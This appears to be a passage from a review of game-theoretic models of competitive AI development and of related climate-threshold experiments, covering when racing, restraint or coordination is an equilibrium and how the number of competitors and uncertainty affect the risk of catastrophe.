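Leading is better than following when πV is greater than I, whatever the size of D. But leading has a positive expected payoff only when πV is greater than I + (1 − π)D. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the suicide region, in which a state deploys even though it expects to lose by deploying.

For example, if I = 1, π = 50% and D = 10, a state would rather lead than follow once the prize exceeds 2, but deployment has a positive expected value only once the prize exceeds 12. At a prize of 6, the leader expects −3 and the follower −5. If D rises to 100, the lower threshold stays at 2 and the upper one rises to 102. A worse catastrophe therefore enlarges the suicide region without discouraging either state from deploying.

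The continuous-time setting contributes little to this result. The value of AGI, V, fluctuates over time in the model, but both limits come from comparing payoffs at deployment, and Tan notes that V's earlier path does not affect them.

The result depends on the assumption that the rival is already racing and will deploy if the other state waits. At a prize of 6, each state would get 0 if both refrained and an expected −3 if it deployed alone. Joint restraint would therefore also be stable in the suicide region if each state could count on the other to refrain. Tan contrasts his model with a 2025 RAND report in which Abraham, Kavner and Moon consider the choice before a race begins and find that restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first.

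The comparison also leaves out any safety gained by waiting. In Tan's model, π rises with the time spent on safety research, but he compares leader and follower at the same moment and the same π. If one state's restraint delayed the first deployment long enough to raise π from 50% to 60%, then with D at 100 and a prize of 6, deploying now would yield −48 and waiting would yield −40. Waiting would then be better, and the size of the catastrophe would again affect the choice.

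Finally, the winner must take almost the entire prize. As the follower's share approaches one half, the advantage of being first shrinks, so the prize needed to make leading worthwhile grows without limit.

Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident, would not stop the race by itself. It might convince both states that D is larger than they thought, but D cancels out of each state's decision, so a larger D would not change what they choose. He makes an exception for an accident that leads to new rules, such as his proposed liability for whoever deploys an unsafe system.

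This prediction is weaker than it looks from the algebra. An accident can also lower people's estimate of π. A fall from 50% to 25% would double the prize needed to make leading better than following, from 2 to 4. An accident can also change what each side expects the other to do, which the model holds fixed. In the two-by-two game, an accident that moved both sides' estimates from 10% and 20% to 30% and 40% would turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. The rivals would still have to trust each other, but a promise of restraint would then have some value.

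### The case that racing is forced

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, identify four assumptions behind the view that a state should race: AGI is feasible soon, the first state to control it can dominate the others, national security depends on who gets that power, and some rival is racing or probably will. They cite Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that the survival of the free world would be at stake. On this view, if only one state races, it will dominate the other, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

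Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, extends the argument to companies. A company that accelerates while its competitors hold back gains a first-mover advantage, and one that holds back while they accelerate becomes obsolete. Dasdan concludes that the only equilibrium is for every company to accelerate.

Dasdan's conclusion depends on a high payoff from racing while rivals hold back. Yet he also argues that even a likely winner should prefer joint restraint, because a hasty winner would probably deploy an unsafe system, which makes the expected value of winning negative. Actors who believed that would not race against rivals who held back. Dasdan acknowledges that actors may discount the danger, and his argument for acceleration is more convincing if they do. But it then applies to actors who consider the risk small, and does not establish that those who consider it large are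 forced to race.

### The case that the problem is trust

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in nearly every cognitive task, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that this advantage makes racing unattractive. A rival that expected to be subjugated might attack before the project was finished. A system able to defeat any army would threaten the state that built it if that state lost control of it. Even a system under control would give the few people in charge enough power to overthrow their own democracy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) later took up the risk of attack, warning that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war.

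Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a trust dilemma, another name for the coordination game. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. Holding back is the better choice if a state thinks its rival is at least 11% likely to do the same, so restraint can make sense even when verification is far from perfect.

Katzke and Futerman attribute this tolerance to the wide gap between the payoffs from joint restraint and joint racing, 10 against 1. But the payoff from racing alone matters just as much. If that payoff were 9.9 instead of 2, the gap would be unchanged, but each state would have to be 91% sure that the other would show restraint. If it were above 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman say that a non-negligible probability of war, loss of control or political upheaval is enough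 to make both states prefer restraint. In the two-by-two game, it isn't always enough, since a 10% risk still leaves a prisoner's dilemma when catastrophe is only as bad as winning is good. The probability has to be high relative to what the state stands to gain.

They also give an example in which a state accepts the danger. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. But its decision depends on what it expects of China. If an agreement brought the 20% below 10%, the same reasoning would favour restraint.

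Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum move from one game to the other by changing one payoff at a time:

| Step | Both hold back | Racing alone | Both race | Holding back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not bring domination | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation has benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

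Even if a joint race is more dangerous, the game remains a prisoner's dilemma because each state is still tempted to race alone. That temptation shrinks if the winner might not dominate. Its lead may be too small to be decisive, and rivals could steal the leading system or sabotage the project. Racing alone is then only as good as joint restraint, but a state unsure of its rival would still race, since racing remains better if the rival races. The game becomes a coordination game when the added value of cooperation makes joint restraint better than racing alone.

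Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat only the order of these numbers as meaningful. The order is enough to identify the type of game, but not to determine how much the rivals would need to trust each other to show restraint.

They also question the assumption behind Tan's result. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, because they think no rival is certain to. In 2025 they argued that governments were not yet in a race to AGI, citing low public investment in frontier systems, the movement of researchers between countries and the open release of many leading models. A state that started racing for fear of its rival could therefore provoke that rival to race. This evidence can go out of date quickly, but the argument that racing by one side encourages the other to race does not depend on whether a race has begun.

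### When a pause still leaves a chance of winning

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on a moratorium, models two states that each choose between racing and pausing for safety. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that pauses is slower, but it may still reach superintelligence first, and would do so safely. A safe victory has a payoff of 1 and a catastrophe has a payoff of −C.

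With two equally capable states, a prize that goes entirely to the winner and little uncertainty about what it takes to win, their formulas give these results:

- If C is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause.
- If C is above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

A pausing state still beats a racing one 18% of the time, so the chance of catastrophe is 12.3% if one state races and 15% if both do. That 2.7-percentage-point difference makes pausing the better reply to a racer when C is large. If a pausing state had no chance of winning, the upper threshold would disappear and racing would always be the better reply to a racer.

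A large lead produces a further result, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states followed the same policy. For values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses whatever the other state does, while the laggard races because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. A treaty that satisfies the leader may fail because the laggard still prefers to race.

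Roussel and colleagues do not estimate C. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023 as evidence that governments increasingly fear a loss of control. These show growing concern, but not whether a government considers catastrophe twice or ten times as bad as victory is good. They also chose the 15% figure, based on surveys in which experts disagreed widely. The model therefore shows that self-interest can support a moratorium, but not that it does so now.

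### When the two sides estimate the risk differently

The analysis so far has assumed that both rivals agree on the danger. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to future work, but the two-by-two game shows why such differences matter.

Suppose that A believes the risks are 30% and 40%, while B believes they are 10% and 20%. B thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma, so it races. A would hold back if B did, but since B is racing, A expects −0.1 from racing and −0.3 from holding back alone, so it races too. One side's optimism is therefore enough to start a race that the other side expects to lose from.

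Both sides can end up racing even if both believe the higher risk estimates, because each will hold back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the other will too. If A thinks there is more than a one in three chance that B holds the lower estimates, A races, even if B is just as worried as A.

Greater alarm on one side does not necessarily lead both sides to hold back either. If A believes the risks are 30% and 80%, it holds back whatever B does. B then races alone, and A faces a risk it cannot prevent.

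The rivals may also disagree about which of them is more dangerous. Tan considers a state that believes its own system is safer than its rival's. Its advantage from leading is then

πₒV − I + D(πₒ − πᵣ),

where πₒ is the probability it gives to its own system being safe and πᵣ the probability it gives to its rival's. The catastrophe no longer cancels, but now it encourages racing. With I at 1, D at 10, and probabilities of 60% for its own system and 50% for its rival's, the state wants to deploy first for any prize above zero. If both states think this way, each races to save the world from the other, and at least one of them is mistaken. A warning shot that raised their estimates of D would make both hurry more.

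Shared evidence could help, because if B adopted A's estimates of 30% and 40%, joint restraint would become an equilibrium. But B has reason to distrust a warning from A, since A gains from B's restraint in all four games, even if A intends to race. B is more likely to believe evidence it can check itself.

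## How much safety do developers give up when caution may cost them the race?

The games above allow only two choices, holding back or racing. In practice, a developer mostly decides how careful to be, for example how long to test a system or how much freedom to give it. In several models, safety is a matter of degree, and each actor chooses its level once. A more careful actor is less likely to win in all of these models, but they differ on whether more competitors increase the danger.

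### Skill, risk-taking and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models n teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, which it does with probability 1 − s. Otherwise it works.

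The number μ measures how much skill matters relative to risk-taking. A team that abandons all precautions adds 1 to its score. If μ is 10, that extra point makes up for only a tenth of the range in skill. If μ is 0.5, even the least able team can overtake a fully careful rival by abandoning all precautions.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. At e = 0.1, a team gains 0.1 if it wins instead of a rival, and loses nine times as much, 0.9, if there is a disaster instead of a rival's success.

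### What the teams know about each other

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research at the time, because groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε changes its prospects in two ways:

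- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s and losing (1 − e)s, so the team gains es for each unit of extra chance, or εes/μ in total.
- If it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n, its AI is now more likely to fail. That costs ε/n.

In equilibrium the two effects balance, so

s = μ/(en), or s = 1 if μ is larger than en.

When μ = 2 and e = 1, teams choose complete safety if there are two of them, but s = 0.4 if there are five, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. As more teams join, each team's expected loss from carelessness shrinks because its safety level is less likely to be the one that determines the risk, while its gain from a higher score stays the same.

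Now let each team know its own capability but not the others'. A team with capability x then chooses

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

Weaker teams choose lower levels of safety. A weak team rarely wins, so it seldom suffers the consequences of its own carelessness, and it most needs the extra score it gains by cutting safety. With two teams and e = 1, a team with capability 1.6 chooses a safety level of 0.8, and one with capability 0.4 chooses 0.2.

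If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on its lead Δ over the runner-up. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up has to reduce its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − e)s. The runner-up gains nothing by overtaking as long as s is at most Δ/e, so the leader sets its safety to Δ/e, or to complete safety if Δ/e is above 1. At e = 1, a team with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%.

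Putting numbers into the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues gives these chances of disaster for μ = 2:

| Enmity | Teams | Nobody's capability known | Only one's own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| 1 | 5 | 60.0% | 66.7% | 67.2% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0% | 10.1% | 4.9% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0% | 2.8% | 11.7% |

At maximum enmity, the danger rises as the teams know more. A team that doesn't know its own capability has no reason to think it needs to cut corners. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When everyone's capability is public, two strong teams also cut corners if their capabilities are close, and a close race between the top two is much more likely than a field of weak teams. For large μ, the chance of disaster shrinks in proportion to 1/μ with public information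 and to 1/μⁿ with private information.

At low enmity, the order of the last two columns can reverse. With e = 0.1, a leader that can see it is 0.1 ahead chooses complete safety, but if it could see only its own capability, it might take a needless risk. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend secrecy about capabilities in some situations and openness in others, and add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement requires.

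Adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability, as the fall from 10.1% to 2.8% shows, but it never does when capabilities are unknown to everyone or public. With more teams, at least one is more likely to be strong enough to win without taking risks.

### When luck also decides the race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Two states compete, and state 1 wins with probability

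exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)],

where k₁ and k₂ are the two scores (capability minus safety) and m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 0, the winner is random. A lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time at m = 1 and 88% of the time at m = 10. As m grows without limit, the leader always wins, and the model becomes Armstrong and colleagues'.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then raises the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness (m) also determines whether public information makes a race safer. With μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only if m is above about 6. Below that, a weaker state that can see how far behind it is competes less, and this benefit outweighs the danger from close races. The warning that knowledge makes races more dangerous therefore applies only to races in which a small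 advantage decides the winner.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily and working in secret.

They also use the Cold War to illustrate the effects of information. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. A state that could see a large gap might have given up, but the United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's four. Sputnik, by contrast, was a public success in a close race, and it led President Eisenhower to speed up the American satellite programme. These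 cases fit the model but do not test it, since nobody can measure m for a historical race and other causes could explain each decision.

Experiments offer some further support. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) cites earlier contests in which people often took greater risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the prize. Falling behind also led to unsafe choices in the paper's own simulated race.

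Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner is dangerous. Both states may run risky tests along the way, so they let overall safety be a weighted average,

γ · (winner's safety) + (1 − γ) · (loser's safety),

with γ between one half and 1. The more the loser's safety counts, the less safety both states choose. At maximum enmity, if neither knows its capability, safety is proportional to γ (unless it is already at its maximum), so it halves when γ falls from 1 to one half. Each state still pays the full cost of its own caution in lost speed, but when it wins, part of its safety depends on what the other one did.

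An average still lets a careful state partly make up for a careless one. Under a weakest-link rule, it cannot.

### When the most reckless developer sets the risk

In Polborn's weakest-link model, the probability of catastrophe is F(x_max), where x_max is the highest level xᵢ that any developer chooses, up to a limit of x̄. Polborn calls xᵢ a degree of restraint, but a high x means little restraint, so it is easier to think of it as recklessness. If there is no catastrophe, developer i wins with probability

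xᵢ^α / (x₁^α + … + x_N^α).

The exponent α measures how decisive this contest is. A developer that is 10% more reckless than its only rival wins 57% of the time at α = 3 and 95% of the time at α = 30.

Losing is worth 0, a catastrophe lowers everyone's payoff by 1, and winning is worth πᵢ, which may differ between developers. Polborn illustrates πᵢ with Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the Manhattan Project, who heard in 1942 that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Compton first thought that defeat by the Nazis would be better than any chance of ending humanity, which corresponds to π = 0. He later decided to go ahead if the chance was below about three in a million, which implies that he put some value on winning.

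Developer i's expected payoff is

[1 − F(x_max)] · πᵢ · xᵢ^α / (x₁^α + … + x_N^α) − F(x_max).

Suppose four developers choose level 3, a fifth chooses level 8, and α is 1. Each of the four has a 15% chance of winning. If one of them moves up to 8, its chance rises to 32%, and the risk of catastrophe stays the same because the fifth developer is already at 8. Any developer below the highest level can gain this way, so all developers choose the same level in any equilibrium where they don't randomise. This holds even if some fear catastrophe much more than others.

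For the same reason, maximal recklessness is always an equilibrium. If every other developer is at x̄, one that holds back lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer.

A lower common level can also be an equilibrium if no developer wants to exceed it. The developer that values winning most has the most to gain from exceeding it. The others are content to stay at that level unless this developer moves up, in which case they follow. This developer alone therefore determines which levels are stable.

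### How risky is the best equilibrium?

Polborn works out an example in which the probability of catastrophe rises in a straight line with x. Call that probability P, and suppose that all N developers are at the same level. A developer that raises its x by 1% has two effects to weigh:

- Its chance of winning rises by α(N − 1)/N² percentage points, each worth π if there is no catastrophe.
- The probability of catastrophe rises by 1% of P. A catastrophe costs the developer 1, plus the π/N it could otherwise expect from the contest.

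At the lowest stable level, the gain equals the cost:

(1 − P) · απ(N − 1)/N² = P · (1 + π/N).

Solving for P gives

P = [1 + (N²/(N − 1)) · (1 + π/N)/(απ)]⁻¹,

where π belongs to the most eager developer. Every common level above this one, up to x̄, is an equilibrium too.

Take π = 0.1, so that a catastrophe is ten times as bad as victory is good. The formula only rules out small increases in recklessness. A developer facing several rivals may prefer a large jump, so the table also gives the risk at which no increase of any size pays:

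| Developers | α = 3, formula | α = 3, jumps included | α = 30, formula | α = 30, jumps included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 4.7% | 32.0% | 38.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 34.4% |

When the contest is highly decisive, two developers accept a 41.7% risk of an outcome that both consider ten times as bad as winning is good. As the contest's decisiveness, α, increases further, maximal recklessness eventually becomes the only equilibrium, however little the developers value winning.

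A single eager developer greatly increases the risk. If five developers all had a π of 0.01, the risk at α = 3 would be about 0.5%. If one of them had a π of 0.1 instead, the risk would be 4.7%, the same as if all five had a π of 0.1.

The formula does not depend on how steeply risk rises with recklessness. If research halves the danger at every level of x, the developers become twice as reckless, where that is possible, and the risk returns to its previous level. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds a weaker version of this effect in a simulation of competing AI labs. When safety research becomes more productive, the labs speed up and lose 26% to 34% of the benefit.

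### Why two rivals may be worse than ten

In Polborn's model, a developer without a rival has no reason to take any risk because it wins anyway. Adding a second developer raises the risk to 6.7% at α = 3, but the risk falls as more developers join.

Polborn explains the fall by comparing what a developer gains from recklessness with what it loses. In a crowded contest, a small advantage over everybody else is less likely to decide who wins. The factor (N − 1)/N² falls from 0.25 with two developers to 0.16 with five and 0.09 with ten. The main loss does not shrink, because a catastrophe is just as fatal to the developer that causes it however many others die. A survivor's expected prize shrinks as rivals join, which slightly reduces the loss from a catastrophe, but this matters little if π is small.

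If π is above 1, two is no longer the riskiest number of developers. With π = 3 and α = 3, the risk is 47% for two developers, 50% for three and 49% for four. Polborn considers a π below 1 a mild assumption, since at π = 1 a person would stake their survival on a fair coin toss for the prize. Most people would refuse that bet, but a developer might accept it if they doubt that a catastrophe would be so terrible or dread a rival's victory.

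All these figures describe the best equilibrium, but maximal recklessness remains possible at every group size. Polborn appeals to Hirshleifer's view that players of weakest-link games settle on the best equilibrium. The minimum-effort experiments give reason to doubt this, because although pairs usually reached the best equilibrium, groups of six or more usually ended at the worst one. Adding developers may therefore lower the risk in the best equilibrium while making that equilibrium harder to reach.

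### Speed and safety from the same budget

In Polborn's model, loosening a restriction carries no direct penalty. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms must divide limited resources, such as computing power, between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI.

If more firms share a fixed pool of industry resources, each firm devotes a larger part of its share to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. A year earlier, in a model he published alone, Polborn had reached the opposite conclusion about additional competitors.

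Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In smaller markets, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it races, so it may as well race and hope to win.

A simplified calculation, with the risk held fixed, shows how the number of firms can produce this result. Suppose that AGI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, that each firm loses 10 if it does, and that n equally matched firms compete for a prize of 10. Each firm's expected payoff is 8/n − 2, which is a gain of 0.67 with three firms and a loss of 0.4 with five. But a firm that quits expects to lose 2 if the others carry on just as dangerously, so all five stay in. The same reasoning applies in the suicide region of *Strategic Preemption Under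 Shared Catastrophic Risk*, but here the outcome depends on the number of firms and not only on the size of the prize.

Extra resources always speed up AGI, but their effect on safety also depends on the critical size. In a market with few firms, they can make AGI safer because each firm can put more into both speed and safety. Beyond the critical size, they make AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the risk in a crowded industry but increase it in a concentrated one.

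### What one careful developer achieves

According to UChicago Harris, one firm that credibly commits to more safety should lead its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. In Polborn's model, the same commitment does not improve safety if the competitors don't change their behavior, because they still determine the risk.

Gan obtains an intermediate result with a model in which each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its systems more capable. The labs' hazards add up, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. With three labs that each spend 50% on capability research, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one lab cuts its share almost to zero, the other two reduce theirs to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. If all three cut their shares almost to zero, the risk would fall to 6%.

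These percentages come from a scenario and are not estimates. Gan took the 75% from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the strength of the contest so that three labs would race at the assumed speed. How rivals respond when one of the three labs slows down slightly also depends on the size of the prize. They slow down too if the prize is worth more than three times what each surviving lab is worth without it, and speed up if it is worth less.

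### Does another competitor make the race more dangerous?

The models give different answers:

| Model | Who can cause the catastrophe | Where resources come from | Effect of more competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The winner | Each team has its own capability | Usually more danger |
| Polborn | The most reckless developer | Recklessness has no direct cost | Less danger beyond two, in the best equilibrium |
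| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | The firm that reaches AGI | Firms divide a fixed pool | More danger |
| Gan | Any lab, and the hazards add up | Each lab brings its own computing power | More danger |

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about when a developer's carelessness harms the developer itself. If only the winner can cause a disaster, a team that cuts corners suffers the consequences only if it wins. With ten equal teams, that happens a tenth of the time, so caution seems less worthwhile than with two. If the risk instead depends on the most reckless developer, a team that is more reckless than the rest endangers itself whether it wins or loses. The harm it can expect from that extra recklessness stays nearly constant as the number of teams grows, while the benefit shrinks.

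Gan's model helps to separate the incentive to be reckless from the number of places where something can go wrong. In one version, each lab carries a fixed hazard of its own at any given speed, so a fourth lab adds a fourth source of danger. The contest's contribution to each lab's incentive to speed up is then proportional to

(1 − 1/N) · π/(N + π),

where π is the prize divided by the value of surviving without it. Polborn's formula contains exactly the same expression. So the two models agree about how extra rivals change the temptation to cut corners. At the prize Gan assumes, π = 3, it is strongest with three labs and weakens after that. The total risk in Gan's calculations nevertheless keeps rising from one lab to five, because every lab adds its own hazard. In Polborn's model, a further developer at the common level adds none.

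In the main version of Gan's model, the industry's total hazard at a given speed does not depend on the number of labs. Each of N labs causes one Nth of it, so as more labs join, a lab that speeds up bears a smaller part of the danger relative to what it gains. The chance of catastrophe is about 6% with one lab, which faces the same choice as a fully coordinated industry. It rises to 53% with two labs, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five, where the labs reach the maximum possible research share.

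Where a new firm's resources come from also matters, but less. A firm that takes staff and chips from existing firms divides the same pool into smaller parts, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume, while one that brings new investment enlarges the pool. In Gan's model, every new lab brings its own computing power and the risk still rises. The case against a crowded field therefore doesn't require a fixed pool, though it does depend on whether an additional developer adds a danger of its own.

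## What happens when nobody knows where the danger point lies?

In Polborn's model, developers don't know where the danger threshold lies, so each increase in recklessness adds only a little to the probability of catastrophe. If they knew exactly where it was, they could all stop just short of it. Going any further would mean certain disaster, so no developer would do it, however much it wanted to win. With two developers and a highly decisive contest, knowing the threshold would reduce the risk in the best equilibrium from 41.7% to zero.

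*Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2012) works out the same idea for countries that must cut greenhouse gas emissions. Without a threshold, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. If they know exactly how much they must cut to avoid a catastrophe, and the catastrophe is bad enough, they face a coordination game. Uncertainty about the required amount usually turns the game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

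### From dilemma to coordination and back

Suppose ten players can each supply units of restraint at a cost of 1 per unit. If their combined total reaches 100 units, they prevent damage of 50 to each player.

If every unit prevents an equal part of the damage, the players face a prisoner's dilemma. Each unit saves each of the ten players 0.5, or 5 in total, but the player who supplies it gives up 1 and gets back only 0.5, so nobody supplies any.

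Now suppose the damage is a catastrophe that happens in full unless the total reaches 100. If each player supplies 10, a player who cuts back to 9 saves 1 and loses 50. Supplying 10 each is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though the costs and the total damage are the same as before.

If the required total is equally likely to lie anywhere between 80 and 120, each unit in that range lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1/40. The unit is then worth 50/40, or 1.25, to the player who supplies it, which is more than the player gives up. If the range is 50 to 150, a unit lowers the probability by only 1/100 and is worth 0.5, as in the original dilemma.

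| Units required | Restraint that removes all risk | Value of a unit to its supplier | Is full restraint an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 100 | 10 each | 50 for the last unit | Yes |
| 80 to 120 | 12 each | 1.25 | Yes |
| 50 to 150 | 15 each | 0.5 | No |

The value of a unit equals its cost when the range is 50 units wide. In general, full restraint fails once the range is wider than the damage to each player divided by the cost of a unit.

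With the widest range, the group would be far better off if everyone supplied 15 units, because each player would give up 15 units to avoid losing 50. But in the only equilibrium, nobody supplies anything. Greater uncertainty thus raises the restraint that is best for the group from 10 units each to 15, but reduces what self-interested players supply to zero.

No restraint at all is an equilibrium in every row of the table. If the other nine do nothing, a single player would have to supply at least 50 units before the risk began to fall, and by then would have given up as much as it would lose in the catastrophe.

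The worse the catastrophe, the more uncertain players can be about the danger point and still act to avoid it. If the catastrophe costs each player 500, the critical width rises from 50 units to 500. A player would then supply all 150 units alone if nobody else supplied any. Barrett makes a similar point about the economist Martin Weitzman's argument that the expected harm from climate change might be unlimited. If it were, each country would want to cut emissions as fast as it could, whatever the others did.

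### Two kinds of uncertainty

Uncertainty about the damage has much less effect. If the catastrophe is equally likely to reduce each player's payoff by 20 or 80, the average loss is still 50, and players who care only about average payoffs make the same choices as before. Barrett gives the Millennium Bug as an example. People knew the date by which they had to finish the repairs, but not how much harm computers would do if they misread the year 2000.

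A range with a definite upper end is also a favourable case, because the players can remove the last of the risk by reaching that end. Most probability distributions tail off gradually instead. Suppose the required total follows a bell curve around 100 with a standard deviation of 10. In the best equilibrium, the ten players stop at about 112 units, where no player would gain by supplying another, and the chance of catastrophe is 12%. The group as a whole would do best to continue to about 124 units, which would reduce the chance to 0.7%. If the standard deviation is above 20, no player ever gains by supplying a unit, and restraint collapses.

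### Experiments with a known target

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues gave each of six students €40. In each of ten rounds, the students could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, without talking to one another. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they had left. If the fund fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing everything they had left, depending on the version of the game.

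If every student contributes a fair share of €20, each keeps the other €20 for certain. If nobody contributes, a student can expect €4 at a 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. Only at 90% does the group clearly gain by reaching the target. Five of the ten groups at that risk reached it, while groups facing lower risks generally failed. Failing was more profitable at 10%, but the five groups that failed at 90% lost money that all their members wanted to keep.

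Barrett attributes the problem to the ban on communication and describes a treaty that would solve it. Each of the six players would pay €20. If one refuses, the other five pay €84 between them and leave the last €36 to the one who refused. That player can then pay €36 and keep €4, or pay nothing and expect €4, both much less than the €20 kept by joining. The five who stay in keep €23.20 each, so they have no reason to regret carrying out the threat. The treaty works only if they can commit to stopping at €84.

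Later experiments support Barrett's view that communication matters. In a study by Tavoni and colleagues, groups were much more likely to reach a known target when players could make non-binding announcements of how much they intended to give. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* also reports better results when players could tell each other how they felt about the game and how they expected it to go, but the messages did not change the behavior of committed free riders.

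### How narrow does the uncertainty have to be?

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested how two kinds of uncertainty affect cooperation in the laboratory. Uncertainty about the damage made little difference, but cooperation collapsed when players did not know where the threshold was.

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) looked for the level of uncertainty at which collective action collapses. In its experiment, 500 students were divided into groups of ten, with ten groups for each level of uncertainty. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips for the group at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member, but if the group bought too few, each member lost €15. Before buying, each student made a nonbinding proposal for the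 group's target and a nonbinding pledge of their own contribution.

An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return, so theory puts the critical width at 15/0.95, or 15.8 chips. The results changed sharply on either side of that line:

| Chips required | Width of the range | Groups that removed all risk | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
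| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row each had at least a 30% chance of escaping the loss. No group in the third and fourth rows had any chance, although those at a width of 20 were only slightly beyond the line. Many students still bought the cheap chips, though purely self-interested students would have contributed nothing. But talking helped least when the groups most needed it, because their pledges became less reliable as the range widened.

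### Playing over many rounds

These students made their decision only once, whereas Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014), in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, used Milinski's ten-round game and let players exchange proposals and pledges. When the target was €120, every group reached it, and the average contribution was €121 per group. When the target could lie anywhere from €0 to €240, the average fell to €101, and the groups' chance of avoiding the loss fell to about 42%.

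That is a serious failure but not a collapse. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, calculate that purely self-interested players facing this range would give only about $11 in total. They repeated both versions in Australia, in dollars, and got nearly the same results. People who can watch each other over ten rounds may therefore cope with uncertainty better than the theory implies, although the one-round and ten-round experiments also differ in group size and payoffs.

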